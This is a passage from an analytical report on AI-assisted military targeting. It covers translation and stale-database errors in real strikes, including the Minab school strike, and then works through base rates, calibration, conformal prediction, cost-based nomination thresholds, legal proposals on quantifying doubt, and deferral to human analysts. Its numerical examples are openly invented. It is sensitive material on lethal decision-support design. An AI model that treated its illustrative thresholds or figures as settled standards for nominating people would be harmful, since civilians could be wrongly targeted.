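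The other error was a mistranslation. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". The machine chose the wrong meaning, which could have put people who were discussing payments on target lists. The military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, but in this case the checker at first missed the error, and the officer who caught it was there by chance.

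Both stories come from one anonymous officer, and they can't show how often such errors occur or how many go unnoticed. The same report describes a mistake that nobody caught in time. In November 2023 an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon hit the car of Hoda Hijazi, who was fleeing with her family, and killed her mother and her three daughters, aged 10 to 14. A second source familiar with the strike confirmed that it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer thought that AI had probably pinpointed a house, that other intelligence had placed a person in it, and that the error could have been about the house or the car. The military denied using AI in the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

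### The school in Minab

The February 2026 strike on the girls' school in Minab is the best-documented recent case of an attack based on an outdated record, which still listed the school as part of a naval base. The error concerned a building rather than a person.

The correct information existed in several places. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet* (2026) quotes a US official who said an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago. The finding did not spread widely enough among the agencies to reach the people who developed the targets. The Pentagon also had a list of protected sites, but a former Pentagon official said it was well known to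 be out of date, and that staff cuts had then stopped one office's work on updating it.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN investigation in which three sources said the target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". One source added that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the database. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026) adds, also from CNN, that both of the military's target databases marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Under pressure from the Pentagon's leaders to supply targets quickly, analysts first updated the missile launchers and aircraft that most directly threatened US forces. When the war began, many lower-priority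 entries still relied on old information, some of it ten years old.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery. He still called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

It is less clear how much AI contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, though it does not directly create targets. The newspaper's official sources suspected human error. Bloomberg published its own investigation in September, and a Russian-language summary, *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"; Kalinin, 2026), reports that the Pentagon relied on outdated data, satellite images and Maven. The two accounts are compatible,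 because Maven could have displayed a label from an old database entry without any model misreading an image. In that case, a rule against using expired entries might have saved the school, but a more accurate model would not have.

Other parts of the story remain in dispute:

- President Trump blamed Iran in March and said in late June, "I don't think it was us." According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, despite the preliminary inquiry's finding.
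- Counts of the dead differ. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have given higher figures.
- Defense Secretary Hegseth alleged in March that schools in Iran were in use for launching attacks. Experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer replied that a position beside a base, or even inside it, does not make a school a legitimate target.

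The official findings could settle some of this, but they were slow to appear. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had held it since. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that military leaders had not yet ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. Hegseth had promised to release them "when the appropriate time is right".

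Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This could help, since software can compare thousands of database entries with recent images far faster than analysts can. But if CNN's source is right, a tool had already detected that the site in Minab had changed. The new checks will protect people only if their results appear in the entry that planners use and an expired entry stops a nomination.

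### What a record must carry

A building can at least be photographed from above on any clear day. The van driver may change his job, his phone and his loyalties without any satellite noticing, so a record about him needs more support than an entry about a wall. Before the assistant relies on a record, the record should contain:

- Its source, traced to the original observation, with a note of any other records that come from the same informant, phone or camera. A translation should keep the original attached.
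- The date of the observation, the date on which someone last confirmed it, and the date after which the assistant may no longer use it. A phone's location may expire within minutes, a man's role in a group after some months.
- What it shows, in words no wider than the observation. "This handset called that number on 3 March" is a record. "The driver is in contact with a fighter" is a conclusion, and it is false if his brother made the call.
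- What would contradict it, and whether anyone has looked. For the driver's phone, that would include a new night-time address, a different voice, or a neighbour who saw him give the handset away.

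## Estimating the probability and setting the threshold

Even a traceable, recent and narrowly worded record usually only makes it more or less likely that the van driver is a fighter. An assistant has to combine such records into a probability and compare it with the nomination threshold, the probability below which it does not nominate a person. Data can inform the probability, but the threshold depends on how much worse it is to nominate a civilian than to miss a fighter, which somebody has to decide.

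### From error rates to a probability

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. The fighters are the only lawful targets, and all the figures in this example are invented. An assistant marks 90 per cent of the fighters as targets and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the civilians. Its list therefore contains 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. Of these 36,700 people, 26 per cent are civilians, even though the assistant is right about 99 per cent of the city's civilians.

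Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, explains the result. The odds that a person is a fighter after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as common the evidence is among fighters as among civilians. The odds here start at 3 to 97. A mark from the assistant is 90 times as common among fighters, so the odds rise to 270 to 97, a probability of about 74 per cent. The mark is strong evidence, but the probability is no higher because the starting odds were so low.

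If the assistant wrongly marks only 0.1 per cent of civilians, 970 of them end up on the list and their share of it falls to 3.5 per cent. With fewer fighters, the same error rate would produce a higher share.

| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Civilians' share of the list if 1% of civilians are marked | Share if 0.1% are marked |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30,000 | 26% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 79% | 27% |
| 300 | 97% | 79% |

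To keep civilians to 5 per cent of the list, the assistant can wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 700 if the city has 30,000 fighters, or one in 7,000 if it has 3,000.

A force rarely knows the base rate well. If it believes there are 30,000 fighters but there are only 10,000, the original assistant's list will be 52 per cent civilian, and no single nomination will look any different. The list will be about half as long as expected, which is a warning sign. But the list would also be shorter if the armed group had learned to hide better, so the force can't tell from the length alone which has happened.

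Narrowing the search raises the base rate. Among men who visited a known weapons store last week, perhaps one in five is a fighter, and a man the assistant marks would then have a 96 per cent probability of being one. This assumes that the assistant still wrongly marks only 1 per cent of the civilians in that group, which is doubtful because the mechanics, neighbours and relatives who come and go near a weapons store probably resemble fighters more than the average resident does. Developers would have to measure the error rate again among those people before anyone relied on the 96 per cent figure.

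### When 95 per cent means 95 per cent

So far, everyone the assistant marks has the same probability of being a fighter. Many assistants instead give each person a score. A score can serve as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often people with that score turn out to be fighters. For example, about 80 of every 100 people who score 80 per cent should turn out to be fighters.

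Press reports describe Lavender as rating people on a scale of 1 to 100, but such a rating need not be a probability. Wolf treats it at one point as the probability that a person was a militant, and at another as probably a measure of how many of the chosen signs the person showed. These are different quantities. Where fighters are rare, someone who shows 90 per cent of the signs may still be more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

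To measure calibration, developers need people whose status investigators have established without using the assistant. They group these people by score and count the fighters in each group. The table shows invented results for 500 people.

| Stated probability | People checked | Fighters found | Actual share | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
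| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average of the gaps weighted by group size, and here it is 9 points. This average obscures the most important problem, which is that the gap is largest at the highest probabilities, where the nominations come from. A force that nominated only the people at 95 per cent would expect five civilians in every hundred nominations, but 20 would be civilians.

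A well-calibrated assistant can still be useless. If 3 per cent of the adults in a city are fighters, an assistant that gives every adult a probability of 3 per cent is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone find a fighter. Developers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where a fighter counts as 1 and a civilian as 0. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score more. Giving a civilian 60 per cent adds 0.36 to the sum before averaging, while 90 per cent adds 0.81. But when nearly everyone is a civilian, an assistant can get a low score without telling fighters from civilians. The one that gives everyone 3 per cent scores about 0.03, so a developer who reports a low score should also report what that assistant would have scored on the same people.

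Once developers know that a stated 95 per cent has been right only 80 per cent of the time, they can change the display to 80. The correction stays accurate only while new cases resemble the ones they checked. The people whose status a force has firmly established tend to be captured fighters, well-known commanders, and civilians whom somebody had a reason to vet. The correction may therefore be wrong for someone unlike them, such as a van driver with a second-hand phone.

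War also changes the population after the measurement. Suppose a person in the invented city has a well-calibrated 95 per cent probability of being a fighter, or odds of 19 to 1. If 20,000 of the 30,000 fighters then leave, and the rest behave as before, the odds fall by two-thirds and the probability drops to about 86 per cent. Anyone who knows how many fighters left can calculate this correction by hand.

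A change in behaviour is harder to correct. Suppose so many families flee a bombardment and change phones that the original assistant marks 10 per cent of civilians instead of 1 per cent. The list then contains 97,000 civilians and 27,000 fighters, so the wrong-nomination rate rises from 26 to 78 per cent. The force can't work out the new rate from the old figures, so it has to check a fresh sample of people when its investigators are probably busy. Until it does, the scores on the screen will look as precise as before.

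### Confidence from a language model

Some assistants use language models to search and summarise files, so part of the evidence may come with a confidence level that a language model produced. Developers can obtain this confidence level by prompting the model for a percentage, by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or by repeating the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. These methods can give different results. Agreement between runs can also mislead, because a model may mistranslate the same Arabic word in every run.

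Research from 2025 gives reasons for caution. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, Phan and colleagues asked leading models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. The models got few of the questions right and often expressed high confidence in wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues partly blame how developers test models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model will score higher by guessing than by expressing doubt.

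The models in the exam study are now old, and exam questions differ from intelligence files, so these results can't supply an error rate for a current assistant. A force has to measure that rate itself, on the kind of files its analysts use. It has to test the model's words for probability as well as its percentages. If a model writes that the driver is "probably" a member of the group, developers can collect a few hundred checked files in which it wrote "probably" and count how often it was right. Without that count, an analyst can't tell whether the word means 55 per cent or 90.

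### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set may contain only "fighter" or only "civilian" when the evidence about the driver is strong, but it contains both when the evidence is weak.

Suppose developers want each set to contain the true label at least 95 per cent of the time, for fighters and for civilians separately. They rank 99 known civilians from the lowest score to the highest. The 95th scores 70, so "civilian" stays in the set for any new person who scores 70 or less. They then rank 99 known fighters from the highest score to the lowest. The 95th scores 40, so "fighter" stays in the set for anyone who scores 40 or more. The driver, who scores 55, gets both labels. Someone who scores 85 gets only "fighter", and someone who scores 20 gets only "civilian".

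The method guarantees that a new civilian's set will include "civilian" with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and likewise for a new fighter. This holds for any underlying model, even a poorly calibrated one, though a bad model will produce many sets with both labels. The method requires only that the new person be exchangeable with the people the developers checked, meaning that reordering them all would not change any of the probabilities. In practice, the new person must come from the same population as the people checked.

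It matters that the developers treated fighters and civilians separately, because a simpler version guarantees only that 95 per cent of all sets will contain the true label. In the invented city, an assistant could meet that guarantee by answering "civilian" for everybody, which would be right 97 per cent of the time.

The guarantee limits the false positive rate, which is easy to mistake for the wrong-nomination rate. Up to 5 per cent of the city's 970,000 civilians, or 48,500 people, could receive the single label "fighter" within that limit. Even if all 30,000 fighters received it too, civilians would make up 62 per cent of the people with that label. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, developers would need to check at least 999 civilians, and up to 970 civilians in the city could still receive the wrong label.

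War undermines exchangeability for the same reasons that it undermines calibration. The method compares new civilians only with known civilians, so it still works if the number of fighters changes, but not if civilians start to behave differently. If the developers checked their 99 civilians before the bombardment, families who have since fled are in effect a different population, and the method may label far more than 5 per cent of them "fighter". Statisticians have devised versions that reweight old cases or adjust the cut-offs over time. These need either a good estimate of how the population has changed or a steady supply of new cases with known status, and a force at war may have neither.

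Despite these limits, the two-label answer has a practical advantage over a score, because an operator may read "55" as a weak nomination but would find it harder to read "fighter or civilian" as any kind of nomination.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the driver's probability of being a fighter is well calibrated. Call it p. Let Cw be the cost of nominating a civilian and Cm the cost of missing a fighter. If the assistant nominates the driver, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × Cm. Nominating him has the lower expected cost only when

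(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. If nominating a civilian is 19 times as bad as missing a fighter, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent. A ratio of 4 to 1 gives 80 per cent, and 99 to 1 gives 99 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent.

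The formula applies to each person, and a list that meets the threshold on average can still include people who do not. In Wolf's example, someone who shows every sign in a set has a 99 per cent probability of being a fighter, but only half of the fighters show every sign. A commander who wants to find more of them can accept people who show 90 per cent of the signs, but this also nominates more civilians. With invented numbers, requiring every sign might nominate 15,000 fighters and 150 civilians, and the looser rule might add 9,000 fighters and 950 civilians. The longer list is still almost 96 per cent fighters, so it appears to meet a threshold of 95 per cent, but the people added by the looser rule are only about 90 per cent fighters and, as a group, fall below the threshold.

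It is safer not to lower Cw on the grounds that a human will check every nomination. If operators were expected to catch half of the wrong nominations, this discount would halve Cw. A ratio of 19 to 1 would become 9.5 to 1, and the threshold would drop from 95 to about 90 per cent. But operators may be less careful if they believe that the assistant has already applied a strict threshold, in which case each safeguard would weaken the other. A force that wants to count on its operators should first measure how many wrong nominations they actually catch.

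### What lawyers have proposed

For more than a decade, lawyers have considered putting numbers on doubt. *Out of the loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) discusses autonomous weapons, but much of its reasoning applies to targeting assistants. It suggests that software could attach values to what its sensors detect and compute the likelihood that someone is a lawful target. A small body, possibly a child's, would lower the figure substantially, while carrying a weapon or launching a missile would raise it. Someone would then set the level of doubt at which the system must refrain from attack.

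Schmitt and Thurnher's test is whether a reasonable human attacker with the same information would hesitate. They don't specify a level of doubt. Since the answer depends on the situation, they would let commanders adjust the system's setting before launch, and perhaps remotely afterwards, for example if they receive intelligence that displaced civilians have entered the area. Commanders could use a system with a fixed setting only where that setting was reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that measuring doubt precisely and accounting for the circumstances will be very difficult.

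Vestner (2024) argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that armed forces will have to define the exact level of certainty that counts as an absence of doubt, because software needs explicit parameters. Vestner gives the example of 80 per cent certainty that a presumed civilian is not a civilian, but allows the threshold to vary with the situation, the target and the expected collateral damage. Vestner sets the minimum at 50 per cent, because below that level the uncertainty exceeds the certainty.

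Under the threshold formula, a threshold of 80 per cent is right only if nominating a civilian is four times as bad as missing a fighter. At the 50 per cent minimum, the two mistakes count equally. Many people would find that hard to accept when the decision may kill a civilian, so the minimum is better understood as the lowest threshold a force may use than as the one it should use.

Vestner also expects numerical thresholds to spread, as allies who operate together share their settings and commanders start to apply the same definitions even when they use no AI. On this view, the standard of the reasonable commander acting in good faith is likely to give way to statistical certainty. If so, a number that an engineer picked as a convenient default could shape the law for everyone.

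Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold. They argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality in which the value of the desired effect times its probability must exceed the value of the unintended harm times its probability. The probability of the desired effect is the product of the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the attack kills the target, and how closely the death is linked to the military result.

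If the link is perfect and a person is equally likely to die whatever their status, the inequality reduces to the threshold formula, with the value of the desired effect as Cm and the value of the unintended harm as Cw. Schmitt and Schauss do not take this step, but it makes their approach easier to compare with the others. Their third factor is a useful addition, which they illustrate with an insurgent commander whose group may quickly find a replacement. If killing the commander has only half the hoped-for effect, a threshold of 80 per cent rises to 89 per cent. They warn repeatedly against applying the formulas mechanically, and say that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically.

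A formula that weighs the harms of the two possible errors has the troubling consequence of permitting an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, if the intended target is important enough. If missing a particular leader would be four times as bad as killing a civilian, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and the force could attack someone who is four times as likely to be a civilian as to be the leader. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects to balancing approaches for this reason, and would forbid soldiers to intentionally kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the benefits.

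Above that minimum, Haque too lets the required certainty vary. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is the most demanding of Haque's three levels. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and reasonable belief is enough if they seem about to attack substantially more. The required certainty rises steeply as the target becomes less important, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one.

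*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum but bases it on the evidence instead of the soldier's beliefs. The evidence that the person is a combatant must outweigh the evidence that they are not, which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The article also argues that giving extra weight, above this minimum, to the difference between killing and letting die counts the same consideration twice. For software, a standard of evidence is easier to apply than one of belief, since a program has no beliefs to examine. But people usually take a preponderance to mean anything over 50 per cent, so nearly half the people on a list that only just met the standard could be civilians.

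Geoffrey Corn, in work that Schmitt and Schauss also describe, borrows increasingly strict standards from American search-and-seizure law. In his scheme, reasonable suspicion is enough to attack enemy soldiers and military equipment during conventional fighting. An attacker needs probable cause for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from active hostilities. Under these standards, an assistant that looks for fighters without uniforms could not use the same threshold for every kind of target.

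The formula can raise the threshold above a fixed minimum when a target is unimportant or the attack can wait, but it should never lower the threshold below that minimum, however valuable the target is. Where to set the minimum is a matter of judgement, but there is a strong case for setting it well above 50 per cent when a force is working through a list and nobody is under immediate threat.

### Objections to putting a number on doubt

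In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) argues that relying on computational models can displace the judgement that the law requires. Dorsey traces this reliance to the Vietnam War, when the US military tracked its control of the countryside with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which produced impressive statistics from subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. Dorsey's main concern is proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula can settle what is excessive, because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

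Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) discusses the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" that several militaries have used, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a commander may approve a strike without asking a superior. The cutoff determines who has to approve a strike, but Dorsey warns that it can also anchor commanders' judgement, so that deaths below it come to seem acceptable. A 95 per cent threshold could similarly lead operators to treat everyone above it as a confirmed fighter, and a 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian as something the rules allow.

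This objection is stronger against setting a threshold than against estimating a probability. Whether the van driver belongs to the armed group is a question of fact, and estimating how likely it is doesn't replace any moral judgement, but deciding how much doubt is acceptable before attacking him requires one. An assistant that produces a list can't avoid having a cut-off, because the list ends somewhere and the last person on it has some probability of being a civilian, whether or not anybody has worked it out. Refusing to write down the threshold leaves the decision to whoever configured the software.

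Dorsey's worry about anchoring does support restricting how forces use the number. A score below the threshold should be able to stop a nomination, but forces should never treat a score above it as justification for an attack. Even when the score is 96 per cent, they should still find out who has the driver's phone.

Stating the ratio of harms behind a threshold partly answers another criticism, that a number hides the judgement used to set it. A bare "95 per cent" sounds technical, and it doesn't show whose deaths were counted or how they were compared with the harm that a missed fighter might do. If a commander lowers the threshold from 95 to 85 per cent, the change looks modest, but it means that nominating a civilian, which used to count as 19 times as bad as missing a fighter, now counts as less than six times as bad. Most officers would be asked to justify the change if it were put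 to them for approval in those terms.

Haque's later work, as Schmitt and Schauss describe it, requires the evidence to have enough weight or reliability to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgement. A probability does not measure that weight or reliability. Two records might put the driver at the same 95 per cent as six months of observation. A single new fact, such as a neighbour's remark that he sold the phone, could lower the first figure to 10 per cent but hardly change the second. Developers can test for this by removing one record at a time and recalculating. If the nomination depends on a single record, the 95 per cent is much less secure than it looks.

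The most serious difficulty is scale. If a human team nominates 100 people with an average certainty of 97 per cent, about three will be civilians, but if an assistant nominates 10,000 people with the same average certainty, about 300 will be. Operators may reject some of the wrong nominations, but an attack on a wrongly nominated person may also kill their family. Dorsey quotes a 2024 ICRC report's warning that algorithms trained on overly permissive rules will bring death "at greater speed and on a larger scale".

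The threshold ought to rise as the list gets longer, because a force usually nominates commanders early and reaches guards and occasional helpers later, so missing the next fighter matters less. A defender of the fixed threshold can answer that the longer list also contains 9,700 fighters, and that nominations justified individually are still justified when added together. This would be a good answer if the 10,000th person mattered as much as the first. But if a guard matters a quarter as much as the fighters for whom the force chose a ratio of 19 to 1, the ratio becomes 76 to 1 and the threshold almost 99 per cent.

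The errors on a long list may also cluster. Three hundred is an average, and the real number could be far higher if one misleading sign affects a whole district. A force can limit this risk by setting a ceiling on the expected number of wrong nominations as well as a threshold for each person. With a ceiling of 30, a list of 10,000 people would need an average certainty of 99.7 per cent. If the assistant can't reach that, the force has to nominate fewer people.

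## Deciding whether to flag, defer or refuse

If the threshold is 95 per cent, an assistant that judges the van driver 70 per cent likely to be a lawful target will not nominate him, but somebody still has to decide what happens to his file. Listening to one phone call might settle the question, or there might be nothing more to find out. Machine learning researchers have long studied when software should answer, ask or decline, but most of their methods need some changes before they suit targeting.

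### When to give no label

An ordinary classifier labels every case. Some software can also decline to label a case, which engineers call the reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this idea to C.-K. Chow, who studied it in 1957. The term applies whether or not a human looks at the unlabelled case afterwards.

Suppose that either kind of wrong label carries a penalty of 1, and that giving no label carries a penalty of c. If the driver is a fighter with probability p, the label "fighter" has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and the label "civilian" has an expected penalty of p. Chow's rule is to give no label whenever c is lower than both. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example in which c is 0.2. With that penalty, the software would label the driver a fighter if p were above 80 per cent and a civilian if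 p were below 20 per cent, and would give no label in between. It wouldn't need an estimate precise enough to distinguish 88 from 96 per cent, because both are above the upper threshold.

In targeting, mistaking a civilian for a fighter is worse than mistaking a fighter for a civilian. Suppose, with invented figures, that nominating a civilian carries a loss of 19, missing a fighter a loss of 1, and a further check a loss of 0.5, including the expected loss from any mistakes that remain after it. The check then has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the person is a fighter is between 50 and about 97 per cent. The threshold formula, which compares only nominating with not nominating, gives a threshold of 95 per cent for the same two errors. A further check can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who has already passed the threshold, if the loss from checking is small enough.

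Under the law, a person whose status is in doubt already counts as a civilian, so the lower cut-off of 50 per cent affects only whose files an analyst should review.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for giving no label. One is ambiguity, where the features do not separate the classes. For example, the phone records look the same whether the driver or his brother called a fighter, and more training data of the same kind won't help. The other is novelty, where the case is too unlike the training data. A sensor may have broken, the population may have changed, or someone may have constructed the case to mislead the model. An assistant should report which reason applies, because resolving ambiguity takes a different kind of observation, while novelty means the score may be worthless.

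Hendrickx and colleagues also compare ways of building the reject option. If a separate filter screens cases before they reach the classifier, it is clear why a rejected case received no prediction. But the filter typically catches only novel cases, because it has no access to the classifier's output. Developers need a second check, based on the classifier's confidence, to catch ambiguous ones as well, and how well that check works depends on how reliable the confidence estimates are.

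### Answering fewer cases

A selective classifier is software that answers only when its confidence is high. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and developers usually accept lower coverage in return for fewer errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a model would label 80 of 100 files correctly, the ideal system answers only those 80 and makes no mistakes. If it has to answer 90, at least ten answers will be wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 89 per cent.

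Real systems fall short of this because some files are ambiguous, the model may be too simple or rank its answers badly, and there may be too few test cases to set the cut-off well. A change in the population adds further errors. Rabanser and Papernot also show that the usual recalibration does little to help, because it rescales the scores but rarely changes their order. If developers correct every "95 per cent" to "80 per cent", the displayed scores become more accurate, but the same people remain at the top of the list. To improve the order, the assistant needs information that separates good nominations from bad ones, such as whether a phone has recently changed hands.

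Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because an assistant can score well by answering only the easiest files and labelling them all "civilian". Developers should instead report the wrong-nomination rate and the share of fighters the assistant still finds at each threshold.

Even if an assistant's overall rate of wrong nominations is low, the rate can be high for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers that can decline to answer when unsure on five sets of images and texts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. On a task about pairs of sentences, answering only half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, while the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95. On a set of celebrity photographs,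 the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was most confident about that group when it was wrong.

Misleading signs explain much of this. In one of the five sets, the models had to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. A targeting assistant could similarly mistake ambulance crews for fighters because they drive towards the fighting, keep irregular hours and take calls from fighters' phones. A higher threshold would remove many ordinary civilians from the list but might leave the ambulance crews on it.

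Jones and colleagues got better results from models they had trained to be about equally accurate for every group. When these models answered fewer cases, accuracy improved for all groups. Developers have to know the groups before this training, so the developers of a targeting assistant would need to identify groups such as ambulance crews in advance.

### Handing the question to a person

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the software leaves unlabelled, so it doesn't account for people being better at some of those cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed a method they called learning to defer, which takes the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer and can pass a case to a doctor, who can run extra tests. The model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but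 if the doctor is even worse at it, the patient may be better off with the model's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a rule that in its simplest form tells the model to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. The expert may be more accurate because they have information the model lacks. If the assistant's best guess about the driver has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and an analyst who can hear the intercepted calls is right in 90 per cent of such cases, the file should go to the analyst. A colleague who can see only the same phone records as the assistant may add nothing.

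Part of this rule can't apply to targeting. If the only available analyst would be right 60 per cent of the time, and the assistant's guess had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the rule would keep the assistant's guess. That makes sense for a skin lesion, because somebody has to make a diagnosis. But neither guess is good enough to justify attacking the driver, who counts as a civilian under the doubt rule. The method is still useful for choosing who should receive the question.

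The best person to receive a deferred case may change during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, note that existing methods assume constant human performance. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the typical load is 50. In one of their simulated workers, accuracy climbs from 80 to 95 per cent during a warm-up and then declines towards 50. Their system accounts for workload and outperformed earlier methods on image tasks, but the experts were simulated, so the results are weak evidence about intelligence analysts. The system gives the case to the AI when the human is too tired, whereas a targeting assistant would have to hold the file or find somebody who is rested.

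Deferring cases also creates a queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) argues that the decision to defer should depend on how busy the experts are. If an analyst can settle 16 files a day and the assistant defers 40 a day, the backlog after ten days is 240 files. Lowering the threshold for nominating someone would shorten the queue, but only by nominating people nobody had checked. The force should instead narrow the search, add analysts, or send them only the files where an answer is most likely to change the outcome.

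### What one more observation is worth

Suppose the assistant gives each of 100 men a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, and 90 of them are fighters and ten are civilians. As before, missing a fighter counts as one point of harm and nominating a civilian counts as 19, and all the figures are invented. Nominating nobody adds up to 90 points, and nominating everybody adds up to 190. Now suppose an analyst can listen to one call from each man's phone, and hears the man's own voice for 72 of the fighters and one of the civilians. If the force nominates only those 73 men, it wrongly nominates one civilian (19 points) and misses 18 fighters (18 points), for a total of 37.

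The check therefore saves 53 compared with the better of the two choices without it. It is worth making unless the delay and the analyst's time outweigh that saving. Delay often does less harm than it seems to, because the force may find a fighter again next week but can't undo an attack on a civilian. A check is worth nothing, though, if no possible result would change what the force does next, either by itself or together with a later observation. In that case, the analyst should spend the time on another file.

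Wolf makes a similar comparison in legal terms, treating a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, which include delay, missed targets and extra risk to the force's own troops. If two in ten nominations are wrong, a check that halves the error rate spares one civilian in every ten nominations, but if only one in 100 is wrong, it spares one in every 200. The check may therefore be compulsory for a less accurate assistant but optional for a more accurate one.

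### Earlier designs with written rules

The methods so far all use probabilities, but some legal limits are easier to write as rules. The best-known early attempt to do this is the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ron Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons in 2009. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as a separate module that checked each proposed use of force against the law of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any action that broke a prohibition or failed to meet an obligation. If an action passed, the governor looked for the combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release position that was most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.

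Critics objected to the design for opposite reasons. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) argued that the governor might block a wide range of legitimate attacks and make the weapon useless to a military. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that the machine classifies people correctly when fighters wear no uniform. The second problem is more serious, because a rule against attacking civilians will not stop an attack on the van driver if the file given to the governor describes him as a fighter.

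Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, later proposed combining learned models with explicit legal tests. The models predict the results of each possible attack, including its military advantage and harm to civilians. The tests then remove the attacks that would break the law. One test divides the expected harm by the expected advantage and rejects the attack if the result exceeds a set limit. An attack has to pass every test, and the system can block its own use, for instance if a treaty prohibits the weapon. The system repeats the tests until the moment of attack, because the law requires a force to cancel an attack if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

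Keeping the legal tests separate shows which one an attack failed. But Kwik and colleagues' tests depend on telling combatants from civilians, which they concede may remain very difficult in practice. They also say the tests would need formal and legal verification. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value must choose the one that endangers civilians least. As printed, their formula for this rule also selects the second of two targets whenever the two differ in value, even if attacking it would harm far more civilians.

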